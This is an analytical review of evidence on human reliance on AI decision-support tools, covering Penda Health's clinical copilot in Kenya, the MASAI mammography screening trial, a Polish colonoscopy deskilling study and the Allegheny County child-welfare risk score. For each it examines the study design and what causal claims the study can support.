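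### Penda Health: checking clinicians' notes

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of medical training and a year's internship treat most patients. In the first version of AI Consult, used from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda redesigned the tool.

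The second version runs OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the clinician moves on from an important field in the patient's record. A green tick means that the model found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a yellow alert about a baby's fast heart rate. The alert led a clinical officer to listen to the baby's chest, where she heard a sign of a heart defect that she says she would otherwise have missed.

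Penda changed much of this design after watching people use it.

- The software at first ran the model when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient and were reluctant to take them back, so Penda moved the check earlier.
- Acknowledging one red alert could set off another check on an unfinished note, which led to a string of pointless alerts. Engineers removed this trigger.
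- The model gave too many red alerts for incomplete medical histories. Penda relaxed that threshold but kept red alerts for missing vital signs.
- Without a green tick, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming, so Penda added one.
- Staff who sat in on visits found that responses had become slow once many clinicians used the tool at the same time. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

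Clinicians could also rate each response with a thumbs up or down. The share of thumbs down fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% later. Because clinicians rated only one response in eight, these ratings were more useful for finding complaints than for measuring quality.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics had access to the tool. For the other half, it ran in "shadow mode", recording alerts without showing them. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last check of at least one part of the record was red. In the first month this share was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing little. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and told each one how their rate compared with others'. The rate fell to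 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest.

A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which visits had involved AI, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main period, from March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published results imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and both could have been due to chance. Korom and colleagues credit coaching for the later improvement, but the software had also become faster and clinicians had gained practice, so the study cannot isolate the effect of coaching.

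The panel judged visits from the notes alone. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which could make the same care look better. This is especially true of history-taking, where errors fell most (32%). Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

Rewarding clinicians for clearing red alerts is risky because the model's judgements often differed from those of the physician panel. The panel found no diagnostic error in 54% of the visits left in red for diagnosis, but found one in 21% of those left in green. A clinician who always clears the alert will therefore sometimes change a sound diagnosis. A review of only the visits left in red would also miss the errors in those left in green.

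The share of visits whose first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues attribute the fall to learning. They may be right, but clinicians could also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. Having physicians rate the care given during a period without the tool would help to distinguish these explanations.

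Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the rollout, and Penda's review found no case in which the AI's advice had caused harm. One report concerned an infant who died after the tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a further check of the child's breathing. This happened in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear and Penda did not yet record acknowledgements. Nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts.

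Penda's own quality team audited 100 responses from the tool's first version and found none unsafe. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study by Agweyu's group, a panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%. At that rate, the chance of finding none in the audit's 100 responses would have been about one in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably used different standards, which is a reason to have outsiders repeat an internal audit.

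#### OpenAI's part, and the later trial

OpenAI paid for the 2025 study, selected the physicians who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several OpenAI and several Penda employees are co-authors. In *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), OpenAI says that model performance "is no longer the limiting factor". The study gives reason to doubt this, since physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the model's final rating for treatment was green.

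The 2026 trial by Agweyu and colleagues, funded by the Gates Foundation, was a more independent test. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. However, two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an almost identical tool, and this time nobody received extra incentives to use it. Six Kenyan family physicians assessed the results.

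Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's description of this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures could mislead readers, because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI.

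The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, but not a small benefit. One of its authors told WEMU that detecting one would take about 139,000 patients. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the tool improves what clinicians write and plan, but they don't establish whether patients recover more often.

### MASAI: one radiologist or two

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every woman's mammograms. In MASAI, a randomised trial, an AI system gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to Lund University, which led the trial, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the images.

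The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 53,043 women were assigned to screening with AI and 52,872 to standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Earlier results, summarised in ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected with AI. Reading each examination twice takes 2,000 readings for 1,000 women, and a 44% cut leaves 1,120. If every examination in the AI group had either one reading or two, only about one woman in eight had two.

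The number of interval cancers is a better test of whether screening has improved than the number of cancers found, because some of the cancers found would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. According to HealthDay (2026), there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard reading.

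These rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, a reduction of 12%. The trial showed non-inferiority, as it was designed to do, meaning that the AI arrangement was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. It was too small to show that AI was better. A rough calculation from the two counts gives a 95% interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The medical reference service epocrates also gives a sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, of 73.8%. If that figure is for standard reading, screening found about 262 cancers in that group. Finding 29% more with AI would make about 338, for a sensitivity of about 80%.

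On these figures, the AI arrangement found about 76 more cancers at screening but prevented only about 11 from appearing later. The other 65 or so might have appeared at the next screening, years later, or never. Longer follow-up would help show how many of these women benefited from early treatment and how many had treatment they did not need.

Because women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI support, the trial supports a causal claim about AI-supported screening as a whole. The results do not separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images. A low score might make a radiologist reading alone less careful, for example, while the marks more than make up for it. The results also do not show how often radiologists dismissed correct marks or accepted wrong ones.

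A screening programme that adopts the arrangement cannot rely on interval cancers for early warning. If it screened 50,000 women a year, it would expect 88 interval cancers at the standard rate, and chance alone could easily change that number by 18 in either direction. A 20% increase might therefore go unnoticed, and the full count would arrive two years late. The programme would also have to track measures that are available sooner, such as the share of women who get two readings and how often readers disagree with the AI.

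### Polish colonoscopy: detection without the AI

During a colonoscopy, AI can mark possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer, on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether regular use of such a system affects how well doctors perform without it. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in Poland before and after AI came into routine use. According to a press report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2025), it covered more than 1,400 of these examinations from the three months before and the three months after the change.

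Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before exposure to AI and 22.4% after. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. It also reports an odds ratio of 0.69 for exposure to AI after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of 0.73, so differences in age and sex do not explain the fall.

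Loss of skill is one possible explanation, but the study's design does not rule out several others. The researchers say only that continuous exposure "might" reduce detection. The paper prompted letters from Levartovsky and Kopylov and from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), among others.

Anything else that changed between the two periods could have affected detection. Doctors may have been busier, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex. Hospitals that had not introduced AI would have been a useful comparison. If their detection rate had also fallen by four points over the same months, AI could account for only two of the six points.

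Detection with AI was not significantly higher than before AI was introduced. The tool may have only made up for skills the doctors had lost, but a general decline would explain the result equally well, because busier clinics or different patients would lower detection both with and without the tool.

Doctors might also have kept their skills but paid less attention. Someone used to a marker on the screen may wait for it even when the system is off. Attention could recover within days of a reminder, but lost skill would take practice to rebuild, so a hospital would need to know which problem it had. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. Other endoscopists have since reported stable detection over long use of AI, with no sign of lost skill, though they also call for larger and longer studies.

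The finding is still a good reason to monitor how doctors perform without AI, since a six-point fall would mean that they missed adenomas in about six more patients out of every 100. A hospital could regularly turn the system off for randomly chosen sessions and follow the same doctors over time.

### Child welfare: wrong scores on the screen

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's predicted risk of being removed from home was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

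The county later discovered that database faults had set some of the tool's inputs to zero, so workers had seen some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. They analysed 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate.

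Workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool's introduction, but the mix of reports they chose changed. Among reports whose recalculated scores qualified them for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. After the tool's introduction, workers' decisions also matched the recalculated scores better than they matched the scores shown on screen.

| Reports after the tool's introduction | Investigated |
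|---|---|
| Shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Shown as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other reports shown a score of 11–15 | About 30% |

Workers were good at noticing scores that were too low but less good at noticing those that were too high. Outside the highest range, they treated reports with scores that were too high much like correctly scored ones. Even among reports wrongly shown as mandatory, they investigated 57%, so social workers visited families whom the corrected tool would not have put in the mandatory group.

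De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why workers caught so many errors. They had heard the call, they could look up the original records, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. New staff might do worse. The tool also gave no explanation of its scores. Showing its inputs might have exposed the fault sooner, or discouraged workers from opening the records.

The recalculated score is a prediction, so agreement with it does not prove that a decision was right. The investigators' findings are better evidence. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11–15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others. But as in the biopsy example, the records do not show what investigators would have found in the reports that workers closed.

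The fault erased information about a family's past, so it mainly lowered the scores of families with a recorded history. Workers could still see that history on their screens. A fault that also affected those records would have been much harder to catch. Recalculating a hundred scores a week from the original data would probably have revealed this fault quickly, even if no worker had noticed it.

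### Comparing the studies

| Study | Operators' reliance | Outcome | Causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda, 2025 | In part: whether clinicians cleared red alerts | Errors in notes; patients' own reports | The tool, with the support Penda provided, reduced errors in notes |
| Penda, 2026 | In part: responses to 1,000 red alerts | Treatment failure within 14 days | The tool improved notes; its effect on patients is unclear |
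| MASAI | Not separated from the result of the whole arrangement | Cancers found and missed | The arrangement cut reading work without missing many more cancers |
| Polish colonoscopy | No: it covers work without advice | Examinations in which doctors found an adenoma | None: detection fell after AI arrived, for reasons the study cannot establish |
| Child welfare | Yes: decisions compared with wrong and corrected scores | Cases opened after an investigation | Weak: workers used other information, but the errors were not random |

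The studies that best support causal claims provide the least evidence about reliance. A health service could use MASAI's results to predict what would happen if it adopted the same arrangement in a similar setting, but not to work out what to fix if its own results were worse. The child-welfare study shows how people responded to particular errors, but a county could not use it to predict how many children the tool would protect.

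No study reported RAIR or RSR. Penda came closest, because its software stored the notes before and after each alert. If physicians had also rated the notes from before each alert, Penda could have counted how often clinicians corrected a mistake after good advice and how often they gave up a sound decision after bad advice. Rating both versions of the notes from all 5,666 visits would have roughly doubled the panel's work, but rating both versions for a few hundred visits with red alerts would have been enough for a first estimate.
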